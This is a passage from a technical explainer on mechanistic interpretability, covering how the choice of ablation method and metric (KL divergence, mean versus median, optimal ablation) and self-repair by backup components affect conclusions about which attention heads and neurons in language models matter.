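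The general benchmarks do detect heads that many tasks depend on. Disabling head 1.29 of the same model reduced the average general score by 37.9 points and mathematics accuracy by 81.3. A large drop on a broad test is strong evidence that a component matters, but a small drop is much weaker evidence that the component is unimportant for any particular skill.

### Mean and median

Averaging can also exaggerate a change that hardly affects the task. In *When Mean CE Fails*, Guo, Dennis and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 120 invented facts and tested it with 1,200 newly phrased questions about them. They compared the mean loss on the correct answers with the median, which half of the tokens' losses fall below.

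After the fifth of twelve passes through the training data, the mean loss rose by 60%, but the share of questions the model got wrong rose only from 12.4% to 15.2%. The median loss stayed near zero because most predictions remained good, while a few tokens with very high losses pulled up the mean. Across the twelve checkpoints, the median loss had a correlation of 0.84 with the failure rate when the model always chose its most probable token, and 0.91 when it sampled its answers. The mean loss had correlations of only 0.27 and 0.12.

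This comes from one fine-tuning run, and the researchers compared checkpoints, not ablations. The mean also works well in other settings. In a second experiment, the researchers trained small models on simple stories and used another language model to score their writing. Among models of different sizes and learning rates trained in the usual way, the mean and the median agreed on which of two checkpoints was better 96% of the time, and both tracked those scores closely. The mean and the median disagreed much more often when the researchers trained students on only a teacher's most probable tokens, which improved typical predictions but made the worst ones worse.

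Replacing the mean KL divergence with the median would make dilution worse for a component that affects few tokens. In the example with 5 nats on one token in a thousand, the mean is 0.005 nats, but the median and even the 99th percentile are zero. Guo and colleagues recommend reporting several percentiles alongside the mean. For ablations, researchers also need the largest values and the tokens where they occur, because these may reveal a specialised function.

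### When KL divergence is large and the answer survives

Some components change a model's confidence without changing its answer. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies "entropy neurons" in the final MLP layer. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is, so a less confident prediction has higher entropy.

These neurons add to the residual stream vector in directions that have almost no direct effect on the logits. But they make the vector longer, and the model rescales it to a standard length before converting it into logits. This shrinks the parts of the vector that do affect the logits, which brings the logits closer together and makes the model less confident. A researcher who looked only at a neuron's direct contribution to the logits could easily conclude that the neuron does nothing.

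KL divergence can overstate the damage. Suppose that disabling such a neuron doubles every logit. In the "Mary", "the" and "John" example, the probabilities would become about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. The KL divergence would be 0.19 nats, more than twice the 0.085 nats from the ablation that halved the logit difference. But the logit difference would double and "Mary" would remain the top choice, so the ablated model would still succeed if the task is to choose the right name.

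Real models show the same pattern. In LLaMA2 7B, Stolfo and colleagues replaced the outputs of individual final-layer neurons with their averages over 4,000 tokens. Doing this to entropy neurons had a large effect on entropy but rarely changed the most probable token. In GPT-2 small, they tested neuron 11.2378 on sequences of 100 tokens repeated once. During the repeat, the model can usually copy the next token, so its predictions become very confident. When they capped the neuron's activity at its average over the first 100 tokens, entropy fell by up to 70%.

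The researchers report changes in entropy and loss, not the KL divergence between the intact and ablated models, so the exact divergence is unknown. Their results show that ablating a neuron can substantially change the output distribution while the top prediction usually stays the same. On tokens where it does, the neuron is unimportant for greedy accuracy, but it may still be important for the model's overall performance.

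Neuron 11.2378 slightly increases the loss when the model is right, but prevents a very high loss when the model is confidently wrong. In one passage, the model incorrectly gave "otherapy" a high probability after "Mes", and the neuron reduced the resulting loss. An accuracy test would not show this effect unless the neuron changed the top answer. KL divergence can show the change in confidence, but the researcher still has to check whether confidence matters for the task.

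### Comparing heads by average KL divergence

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues ranked attention heads by "synergy", a measure of how much information a pair of heads carries together that neither carries alone. They then disabled more and more heads in that order and compared the resulting KL divergence, averaged over generated text, with that from five random orders. They did not use KL divergence to rank the heads.

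For each prompt, the intact model wrote a reply, and the ablated model predicted each next token from the same preceding text. This prevents a different word early in the reply from affecting all later comparisons. The researchers averaged the KL divergence over the reply's tokens. Across four model families, disabling heads in order from most to least synergistic produced larger divergences than disabling them at random.

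This supports the claim that synergistic heads, as a group, have more influence on the output, at least for the kinds of prompts used. It does not show that a head with a small average effect is unimportant, because a single decisive token gets only a hundredth of the weight in an average over a 100-token reply. The prompts also covered six kinds of task, from correcting grammar to creative writing, so averaging over all of them would further reduce the measured effect of a head that matters for only one kind.

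In a separate test on mathematics problems, the researchers added random noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads, and accuracy fell more than when they added noise to randomly chosen or less synergistic heads. This makes it more plausible that the difference in KL divergence reflects something useful. But the test used noise rather than ablation and covered groups of heads, so it cannot confirm that any one head with a low KL divergence is safe to remove.

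In their study of sycophancy, Jain and colleagues found that a head can have a large effect without being especially specific to the behaviour. Heads 22.10 and 22.11 had the largest KL divergences, but head 30.7 stood out when they ranked heads by a specificity ratio. A researcher who kept only the heads with the highest average KL divergence could miss the head most closely tied to the behaviour.

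## How the choice of ablation changes the result

Later components of a transformer always receive some value from an earlier one, so a researcher who ablates a component has to choose a value to replace its output. For a typical component of GPT-2 small, this choice can change the KL divergence ninefold on the same prompts. A threshold that suits one kind of ablation may therefore be far too high or too low for another.

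### Five replacements

Let A(x) be the component's output on input x. The five main methods replace it as follows.

| Method | Replacement for A(x) | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | The whole output | Nothing |
| Mean | The average of A over a reference set of inputs | Differences between inputs | Whatever the reference inputs share |
| Resample | A(x′), where x′ is a random input from the reference set | Information about x | The shared part, plus information about x′ |
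| Counterfactual | A(π(x)), where π(x) is a matched, altered version of x | The altered aspect of x | Everything else about x |
| Optimal | The constant a* that gives the lowest average loss on the reference set | All information about x | A fixed value that suits the rest of the model |

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into two parts, A(x) = μ + δ(x), where μ is the average over prompts and δ(x) is the deviation from that average on input x. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only δ(x).

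Zero is an arbitrary value that a component may never output on real text, so the rest of the model may not have learned to handle it. A mean can have the same problem. Suppose a component outputs +1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the other half, and a later component squares this value. The square is always 1, so the model doesn't use the sign. Mean ablation replaces the value with 0, which changes the square to 0 and disrupts the later computation. Resample ablation would correctly show no effect.

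Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, introduced the last method in the table. They point out that the mean is the best constant if the model's output depends linearly on the component and the loss is squared distance. Neither condition usually holds when researchers measure KL divergence in a language model.

Mean ablation can also preserve information about the input that it is supposed to remove. Researchers often compute a separate mean for each token position, but IOI prompts differ in length. If only one prompt is long enough to reach the last position, the mean there is just that prompt's value. Li and Janson avoided this by pooling the later positions.

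Counterfactual ablation is a narrower test. The counterfactual input π(x) might be the same sentence with unrelated names for IOI, or with a starting year that ends in "01" for the range-of-years task, which makes almost any later year valid. A small effect means only that the model does not need the component for the difference between x and π(x).

The method also needs sentences that match token by token. In "Paris is not a city in the country of", the word "not" shifts every later word one position from where it is in "Paris is a city in the country of". Swapping values by position therefore puts information about the wrong word at almost every position. Li and Janson found a similar problem with resample ablation. It did much more damage on IOI, where the sentences follow several templates, than on range-of-years prompts, which share one.

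### A constant that the task needs

Suppose that a component adds 3 to the logits of both "Mary" and "John" at the end of every IOI prompt, and adds nothing where the next word doesn't have to be a name. With the component, the two names have a combined probability of 80%. Removing it lowers the odds of the two names against all other words from 4 to 0.2, and their combined probability falls to 17%. If 2% of positions in general text require a name, its mean contribution to each name's logit over general text is 0.06.

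| Replacement | Value | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.97 |
| Mean over general text | 0.06 | 0.93 |
| Mean over IOI prompts | 3 | 0 |
| Another IOI prompt | 3 | 0 |
| Optimal constant for IOI prompts | 3 | 0 |

The component's output is the same on every IOI prompt, so it carries no information about which prompt the model is reading. The last three methods correctly show this. But the model needs that output to give a name at all, and only a replacement from outside the task reveals that need, so a researcher who used the IOI mean would miss it. A researcher who measured the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" would also miss it, because the component raises both logits equally and the difference would stay the same in every row.

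Mean ablation preserves information that is constant across the reference set. A mean over Python code keeps the information that the text is Python, while a mean over general text mostly removes it. Wang and colleagues took their means over sentences that used the IOI templates with three unrelated names, so their ablations preserved much of what the templates have in common.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known because a tool called Tracr compiled its weights from a program. At each position, the model calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". It uses one of its connections only to pass on each character's position, which does not depend on what the characters are. Zero ablation destroys this information and breaks the model, while resample ablation replaces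 it with an identical copy and changes nothing.

Conmy and colleagues had counted this connection as part of the correct circuit. Their search methods left it out because they used or approximated resample ablation, so the omission looked like a mistake. Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit to match resample ablation and adapted two of the three methods to test single connections. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly.

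Large language models also rely on constants. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) studies a few extremely large values inside these models, called massive activations. They concentrate attention on a few tokens, which adds a nearly fixed term to the attention calculation. When the researchers trained a version of GPT-2 with explicit parameters to supply this term, the massive activations disappeared and performance stayed the same. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) recounts that setting the massive activations to zero severely damages a model, while setting them to their means does little harm.

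Zero and mean ablation should give similar results if a component's mean activation is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) supports this with tests of grammar in seven models. In five of them, mean activations were about 0.0001 or less, and the performance drops under the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, whose means are often far from zero, the correlation was 0.541. Checking a component's mean is therefore an easy way to see whether the choice between these two methods is likely to matter.

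### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can damage a prediction. **Deletion** is the loss of information the model needed about the input. **Spoofing** is damage from information the replacement adds. The new value may belong to another input, so the model responds as if it had received that input. It may also conflict with what other components have computed, which can produce internal states that never occurred in training. Li and Janson want a measure of importance to capture only deletion.

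The KL divergence depends on whether an ablation removes a component's information or replaces it with wrong information. For example, suppose a classifier has two possible inputs, each with its own label, and one component that tells them apart. Without that component's information, a well-behaved model would give each label a probability of 50%, for a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If a researcher instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the model becomes certain of the wrong label and the KL divergence is infinite.

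The gap is still large with less extreme probabilities. If the intact model assigns 95% probability to the right label and 5% to the other, an even split gives a KL divergence of 0.495 nats and a complete reversal gives 2.65. Resample ablation would pick the other input half the time, for an average of about 1.3 nats, more than half of which comes from spoofing.

Miller and colleagues found the same pattern in Pythia-2.8B, on a task where the model recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they replaced the whole model's internal values with means, accuracy was about 33%, as expected from guessing. When they instead used values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy fell to 0% because the inserted values led the model to a wrong answer.

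### Why optimal ablation gives the smallest loss

A **total ablation** replaces the component's output with a value independent of the input. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all qualify. Counterfactual ablation does not, because the counterfactual input π(x) shares most of its words with the original input x. Adding noise to the original output doesn't qualify either.

For any constant a, let g(a) be the average loss over the task's prompts when a replaces the component's output. The loss here is the KL divergence from the intact model to the ablated one. Optimal ablation uses the constant a* that makes g as small as possible. Any other total ablation draws its replacement, R, from some distribution that does not depend on the prompt. For each fixed value of R, the average loss over prompts is g(R), so the overall loss is the average of g(R) over that distribution:

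Δ = E[g(R)] ≥ g(a*) = Δ_opt.

The inequality holds because an average cannot be lower than the smallest possible value. For zero and mean ablation, R is always the same number, so the average has only one term.

Li and Janson conclude that any loss above Δ_opt comes from spoofing, since a* removes just as much information about the input. Some spoofing may remain even at a*, because a component that normally passes precise information to the rest of the model may have no value that represents "unknown".

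This result also means that if zero, mean or resample ablation gives a small average KL divergence on a set of prompts, optimal ablation would give one at least as small. A researcher who finds a small effect with one of these methods therefore does not need to fit a constant to show that the model can make nearly the same predictions without the component's information about those prompts. But a small KL divergence under optimal ablation does not imply a small one under zero ablation, as the "Mary or John" example shows.

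There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson started from the task mean and improved it by gradient descent. If the search stops before it reaches the best constant, the measured loss is higher than the true minimum. They used this procedure on all 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 small, one at a time, and compared six methods on IOI.

| Method | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Optimal loss as a share of this method's loss, median component | Mean KL divergence (nats) |
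|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% | 0.0584 |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% | 0.0405 |
| Resample | 0.828 | 17.7% | 0.0559 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.833 | 31.7% | 0.0412 |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% | 0.0035 |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 88.9% | 0.0296 |

For the median component, zero ablation gives about nine times the loss of optimal ablation, resample ablation nearly six times and mean ablation three times. With a threshold of 0.01 nats, a component whose KL divergence was average for each method would look important under zero ablation but unimportant under optimal ablation.

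Changing the threshold cannot fully solve this problem, because the methods also rank components differently. The rankings from zero ablation and counterfactual ablation have a correlation of only 0.590. Li and Janson consider counterfactual ablation the best of the earlier methods at measuring deletion, so they regard its correlation of 0.907 with optimal ablation as evidence in optimal ablation's favour. Even so, the mean KL divergence under counterfactual ablation is more than eight times that under optimal ablation. The two methods give similar values for the median component, so a minority of components probably account for most of the gap.

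### Circuits with 1,000 connections

Researchers test a circuit by keeping its connections and ablating all the others, so any spoofing comes from thousands of replacements at once. Li and Janson searched for the best IOI circuits under each ablation method. At 1,000 connections, optimal ablation gave a KL divergence 32% lower than counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than mean ablation and 88% lower than resample ablation. For optimal ablation, they fitted only one constant per component and used it at every position after the first, while the other methods could vary their values by position.

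The circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand also scored better under optimal ablation. With this method, the best circuit of the same size had a KL divergence 29% lower than the hand-found circuit on IOI and 42% lower on the range-of-years task. With the other methods, even circuits smaller than the hand-found ones had KL divergences 84% to 85% lower on IOI and 70% to 84% lower on the range-of-years task. Li and Janson suggest that spoofing had made the hand-found circuits look worse than they were. This is plausible, but it assumes that the earlier researchers had identified most of the right components.

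One objection is that fitting constants might train the model to do the task through unrelated components. To check this, Li and Janson fitted constants for random IOI circuits of 400 to 500 connections. These circuits had an average KL divergence of 2.72 nats, compared with 4.53 under mean ablation and 0.18 for a circuit from their search. The constants helped the random circuits, but not nearly enough to reproduce the model's predictions. This check used much less fitting than the main experiments, though further training on a smaller sample helped the random circuits only a little.

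However, random circuits are an easy test because most of them probably lack any complete route from the names to the answer. Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation may bring out mechanisms that the intact model did not use for the task. A small optimal loss therefore shows that the model can do the task without the component's information, but the intact model may still use it.

### What the constant should minimise

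Li and Janson had good reasons to use KL divergence. It compares the full output distributions on each prompt, so it needs fewer prompts than a loss based only on the word that follows. It also prevents a circuit from scoring better than the intact model by leaving out components that make the task harder. But an optimal constant is optimal only for the loss used to choose it, and KL divergence gives little weight to improbable answers.

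Optimal ablation removes avoidable spoofing from the measurement, but KL divergence can still be small when a component affects only tokens with low probability. For example, suppose two answer tokens share 2% of the probability, and one component alone decides which of them gets 95% of that share. If each answer is right on half of the prompts, the best any constant can do is split the share evenly. The optimal KL divergence is then only 0.0099 nats, even though the ablated model can no longer do the task.

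Minimizing KL divergence can also select the wrong constant. Suppose now that the same answer is right on every prompt and that there are two constants to choose from. The first keeps the 95-to-5 preference but raises the probability of "the" from 50% to 60% and reduces all other probabilities in proportion, which gives a KL divergence of 0.020 nats. The second makes the answers equally likely and changes nothing else, which gives 0.0099 nats. The fitting procedure would select the second constant, so the component would look necessary for the preference even though the first constant preserves it.

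The proof does not rely on any property specific to KL divergence, so researchers can fit the constant to a task-specific loss and keep the guarantee for that loss. Li and Janson did this for factual recall in GPT-2 XL, on prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". They replaced the subject's tokens with a constant, restored the normal output of selected layers, and measured how much of the right answer's lost probability returned. They fitted the constant to minimise the remaining drop in that probability, and did not count any rise above the intact model's value as an improvement.

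Their results separated important layers from unimportant ones more clearly than results obtained with the noise that Meng and colleagues used. At the last token, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with 20.2% with noise. For groups of layers centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7%, compared with 7.0% with noise.

The new method also changed a conclusion about where the model recalls facts. Meng and colleagues had emphasised the MLP layers at the subject's last token. With noise, restoring five MLP layers at that token recovered up to 19.3%, more than half of the 33.8% recovered by restoring them at every subject token. With the fitted constant, the figures were 11.1% and 35.2%, which suggests that the subject's earlier tokens matter more than researchers had thought.

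This loss suits a dataset where the right answer has an average probability of 30.6%. It would not suit the low-mass example, where losing the preference lowers the right answer's probability by only 0.9 percentage points. The KL divergence within the answer set, KL(p_A‖q_A), without the factor m, is a better choice there. With this loss, the component that decides between the answers scores 0.495 nats, and the fitting procedure favors the constant that keeps the 95-to-5 preference. But the loss excludes all other tokens, so a researcher who uses it should also report the answer mass and the full KL divergence.

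### Circuit scores that change with the details

The replacement value is only one of the choices that affect a circuit's score. Miller and colleagues list six, including whether to ablate whole components or single connections and whether to treat token positions separately. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same set of choices.

Wang and colleagues reported that the IOI circuit recovers 87% of the intact model's logit difference when all components outside it are mean-ablated. Miller and colleagues retested the circuit and found much higher scores when they ablated connections instead of components. When they also used the circuit's specified token positions, which matches the original description of the circuit most closely, the median was well above 100%. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. Scores also rose with the number of sentences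 used to calculate the mean.

The average also hid large differences between prompts. On some, the circuit recovered tens of thousands of percent of the intact model's logit difference, probably because that difference was close to zero. Calculating the percentage for each prompt before averaging therefore gave a much higher score than dividing the circuit's average logit difference by the intact model's. Miller and colleagues conclude that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology." They think researchers should use zero ablation if they want the circuit to include the decision to output a name, and mean ablation if they only want to study which name the model chooses.

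Zero ablation can also make a circuit look better than it is. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) tested components that its method had linked to a prediction. When the researchers removed those components, the choice of replacement made little difference, with scores of 81% for zeros, 74% for means and 75% for resampling. When they kept those components and replaced the rest, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampling. The researchers explain that zeroing the rest also removes components that push against the prediction, so the right token's logit can end up higher than in the intact model.

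*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of adapting models to low-resource languages, reports a similar mismatch. A three-billion-parameter Llama model kept about 70% of its accuracy when the researchers zeroed every attention head outside one set, but zeroing that set instead reduced accuracy by only about 6%. The researchers suggest that other heads could do the same work as the set, or that zeroing the other heads had removed interference. A high score for a circuit under zero ablation is therefore weak evidence that the components outside it are unimportant.

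### Results that survive a change of method

Some findings hold under several kinds of ablation. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied how consistent circuits are across examples and how specific they are to one task. They used gradient-based estimates to find circuits for six tasks in five models with two to four billion parameters. A task's circuit contained the parts that ranked in the top 10% for at least half of the task's examples. The median overlap between a task's circuit and a single example's circuit was 88.6% for circuits made of attention heads and MLP layers, but only 3.9% for circuits made of individual MLP neurons.

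Zeroing a task's own circuit of heads and layers reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing another task's circuit did. For neuron circuits, the difference was 29.4 points. Only the neuron circuits were therefore specific to a task, but they lacked the consistency of the circuits of heads and layers.

Because zero is an arbitrary value, Li and Subramani repeated the ablations, this time replacing activations with their means over altered prompts for the same task. The differences became 1.6 points for heads and layers and 36.1 points for neurons, so the conclusion about specificity did not change. Across all pairs of tasks, the accuracy drops under the two methods correlated at 0.97 for heads and layers and 0.86 for neurons.

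Circuits found with a second method of estimating importance gave similar results, with some exceptions. In two Llama models, the neuron circuits found with this method looked less necessary under mean ablation. Li and Subramani measure necessity as how much more accuracy drops when the circuit is removed than when a random set of the same size is removed, divided by the intact model's accuracy. This score fell from 0.48 to 0.39 in one model and from 0.49 to 0.36 in the other.

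The mathematics heads that Bair and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B also matter when they are replaced with their means instead of zeroed. Replacing the top five reduced accuracy by 36.3 points on GSM8K and 55.4 points on arithmetic, only four to five points less than zeroing them did. General performance fell by the same amount with both methods.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that a qualitative result can hold across ablation methods even when the size of the effect differs widely. The researchers ablated the 0.1% of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct that seemed most important for language tasks. Accuracy on those tasks fell by 19.6 points when they replaced the neurons' activations with counterfactual values, but by only 6.2 points when they used means. With both methods, accuracy on other kinds of tasks fell by less than 1 point.

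In all three studies, the researchers removed groups of components with large effects and measured accuracy. Agreement between methods here is reassuring, but it is little evidence that they would agree on single components with a small KL divergence, where a modest difference between methods can decide whether a component falls below the threshold.

### A head that mattered only under zero ablation

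In a small experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a researcher working alone nearly reported a result that depended entirely on the ablation method. The experiment used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a layer's internal vector as a combination of learned features. One feature in layer 12 responded when a word or phrase appeared for the second time. To find the attention head responsible, the researcher ran the model on 2,000 artificial sequences in which token A came before token B and then appeared again, so that the model should predict B. The table shows how ablating four of the layer's eight heads, one at a time, changed the feature's activity.

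| Head in layer 12 | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | About 0% | +14% |

Under zero ablation, head 3 appeared to drive the feature. Under mean ablation, none of these four heads reduced it, and no head in the layer changed it by more than about 14%. The researcher attributed the difference to the fact that head outputs were never exactly zero during training, so setting one to zero had unpredictable effects. However, ablating head 6 reduced a different feature by about 30% with either method.

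The choice of reference set may also explain the result. The researcher took the means over the same sequences, all of which contained a repeated token. If head 3 signals that a token has appeared before, its output could be nearly constant across the set, and the mean would preserve the signal the feature depends on. Taking the mean over text without repeated tokens would help to distinguish this explanation from damage caused by an unnatural zero.

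The experiment covered one layer of one model, and the effect sizes came from a single run. It did not test resample ablation, autoencoders of other sizes, or natural examples of learning from context. The mean-ablation result could also mean that the feature depends a little on many heads, or that backup heads can replace head 3. Until someone tests these possibilities, the experiment is best read as a warning against relying on one kind of ablation.

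### Matching the method to the question

A researcher can test the constant part of an output separately by replacing A(x) with A(x) − μ_task + μ_general, where μ_task is the mean output on task prompts and μ_general is the mean output on general text. This keeps the differences between task prompts and changes only what they share. In the "Mary or John" example, it would replace 3 with 0.06 and show that the model needs the constant. The table lists the questions that each method can be used to answer.

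| Question | Method | Reference distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Does the task need the component's information about the input? | Optimal ablation with a task-specific loss, or mean and resample ablation as cheaper checks | Prompts for the task |
| Does the task need the part of the output that is the same on all its prompts? | Replace the task mean with the general mean and keep the variation | General text, compared with prompts for the task |
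| Which difference between inputs does the component carry? | Counterfactual ablation | Pairs of prompts that differ only in that respect |
| Can an engineer delete the component without replacing it? | Zero ablation | None for the replacement value, but test on all intended uses |

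## When other components take over

Every metric discussed so far compares outputs. If later components make up for the one that a researcher has disabled, the output barely changes, so KL divergence, logit difference, answer probability and accuracy all stay near their original values. A better metric or replacement value doesn't help, because the ablated model can still do the task. But the intact model may have relied entirely on the disabled component to do it.

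### AND gates and OR gates

Heimersheim and Nanda use two imaginary circuits to explain the problem. In both, a component C reads from components A and B. C works if either A or B does when the circuit is an OR gate, but needs both when it is an AND gate.

| Circuit | Disable A or B alone in a normal run | Restore A or B alone in a damaged run |
|---|---|---|
| OR gate | Nothing changes | The behaviour returns |
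| AND gate | The behaviour fails | Nothing changes |

In an OR gate, either of two components, A and B, can supply the signal. If a researcher disables one, the other still supplies it, so testing them one at a time would lead the researcher to dismiss both. In a "damaged run", the model runs on an altered prompt, as in activation patching, so both A and B carry the wrong information until the researcher restores one of them.

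For example, suppose two heads can each add 3 to the logit difference, but the second stays inactive while the first is working. Removing the first head gives a KL divergence of exactly zero because the second replaces it. Removing only the second also gives zero because it was inactive. Only removing both shows that the task depends on them.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The best-known case comes from the IOI task. Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name mover heads together to check that they had not overlooked any similar heads, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then searched for heads that had started to affect the logits directly, and called the eight strongest "backup name movers". In normal runs, four of these heads behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names, and two mostly copied the repeated name.

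Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the same effect on their own prompts in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 by 0.28, or about 11%. Removing the eight backup heads as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

Wang and colleagues also proposed a test for this kind of omission, which removes the same set of heads from the proposed circuit and from the full model, then compares how well each still does the task. If the circuit is complete, the two results should be close. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads produced only small gaps, but an optimised search found sets for which the two logit differences were up to 3.09 apart, or 87% of the intact model's logit difference. The circuit included the backup heads but still left out something that could support the task.

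### Direct and total effect

Wang and colleagues guessed that GPT-2 had learned to compensate because of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

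McGrath and colleagues compared two measures of a layer's importance. The **direct effect** is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's top token, with everything else held fixed. Researchers can calculate it from that output alone if they hold the final rescaling fixed. The **total effect** is the change in the same logit when the researcher ablates the layer and recomputes all later layers. Ablation can also disrupt later computations, so they expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect.

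On 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, an attention layer's direct effect on the logit was usually larger than the effect of ablating it. Ablating an attention layer, by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, often caused a later attention layer to increase its own contribution. In one example, layer 20 restored part of the logit lost by ablating layer 18. Late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the top token, and they lowered it less when the attention layer that had promoted the token was ablated. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

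When later components partly undo the effect of ablating a component, they reduce the KL divergence by a larger fraction than the change in logit difference. If they undo 70% of every logit change, 30% of the change remains. For small changes, KL divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the logit change, so only about 9% of it remains. An ablation that would have produced a KL divergence of 0.05 nats without this repair would produce about 0.0045 nats with it.

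Whether a small KL divergence reflects a component's importance depends on how later components respond to its removal. Suppose one component adds 1 to a logit and a later one always subtracts 70% of whatever the first added. Removing the first changes the logit by only 0.3, which is also its net contribution in the intact model, so a small KL divergence describes its net influence correctly. A backup head, however, does nothing until the first component is ablated. The first component contributed the full amount in the intact model, so a small KL divergence understates its contribution.

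### Repair of single heads on ordinary text

McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers on one kind of prompt. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads in several model families on The Pile, a large general text dataset. They replaced each head's output with its value on unrelated text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect on that logit. For example, if ablation removes a head's direct contribution of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, later computation has made up for the other 0.3.

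Ablating many of the heads in later layers led to repair, but the repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from one token to the next. For some heads, the repair exceeded the original effect on some tokens, so the ablated model gave the right token a higher logit than the intact model. Other heads had large direct effects that hardly predicted the effect of ablating them. Rushing and Nanda doubted that any single mechanism could explain this.

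They found two contributors. The first is normalisation, the rescaling step through which entropy neurons also act. Removing a head usually makes the final vector shorter, so the model divides it by a smaller number and all the remaining logits grow. If S is the original divisor and S′ the new one, the right token's logit changes by

(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect.

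Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. On the tokens where a head had its largest direct effects, normalisation made up for about 30% of the direct effect on average, though Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough guide.

Much of this repair cancels out when the metric is logit difference, because normalisation raises the wrong answer's logit too. If the wrong answer's logit was 12 and the head did not affect it, it rises to 12.24 while the right answer's falls to 14.79. The difference drops from 3 to 2.55, so the metric captures 0.45 of the 0.5 that the head contributed.

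The second contributor is a few neurons in the last MLP layer that partly cancel a head's output and stop when the head is removed. In Llama-7B, the most active of these neurons compensated for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases tested. Different neurons compensated on different prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no single neuron ranked among the top ten compensating neurons on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

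Rushing and Nanda are fairly optimistic about circuit discovery despite these results. A few components matter far more than the rest, so they usually remain visible even after a large percentage reduction in their measured effect. The risk of missing a component is greater for those near the threshold and for narrow tasks where repair is nearly complete.

### Tests on newer models

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair has a single explanation: later components already oppose a signal in the intact model, and ablation removes that opposition. They asked Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B whether statements were true. In each model, they found one or two neurons for which swapping in their values from the opposite statement cut the model's preference for the right verdict by more than half.

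They then weakened these neurons' signal in steps. A backup that switches on only after a failure should barely respond at first and then jump, while a component that always opposes the signal should respond in proportion to it. Of 81 later directions (neurons or other fixed directions in the weights), 68 responded reliably in proportion to the signal, and 52 of these opposed it. Straight lines fitted to three settings predicted two further settings reasonably well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation depending on the model. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation in the cases they checked.

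This is good evidence for standing opposition on this task. However, Ahmad and colleagues selected the directions because they promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold for other components. A straight line also doesn't rule out every other smooth response. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the pattern.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that layers often oppose each other even when nothing is ablated. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to write a vector that partly reversed the previous layer's. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the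 next layer's correction changed in response. The pattern was absent from GPT-2, the model behind much of the evidence about ablation.

Standing opposition may not explain all of the compensation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten heads that retrieve information from the prompt in Pythia-410M, one after another. Heads that suppress copying gradually stopped doing so, but backup heads also contributed more. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to the later heads did not trigger this increase, so the backup heads must respond to something less direct than the missing input.

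Some circuits may have no strong backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for the circuits that four models use to distinguish living from non-living things. The researchers removed each circuit and ran the same search on what remained, but the new circuits reproduced almost none of the behaviour. They note that the search could have missed a larger, more spread-out backup.

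### One prompt can hide what another reveals

A small experiment that a data scientist reported online in 2026 shows how much apparent redundancy can depend on the prompt. Each prompt listed four fruits, repeated three of them, and left Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat to name the fourth. The missing fruit was "Mango" in the original prompt and "Orange" in the altered one.

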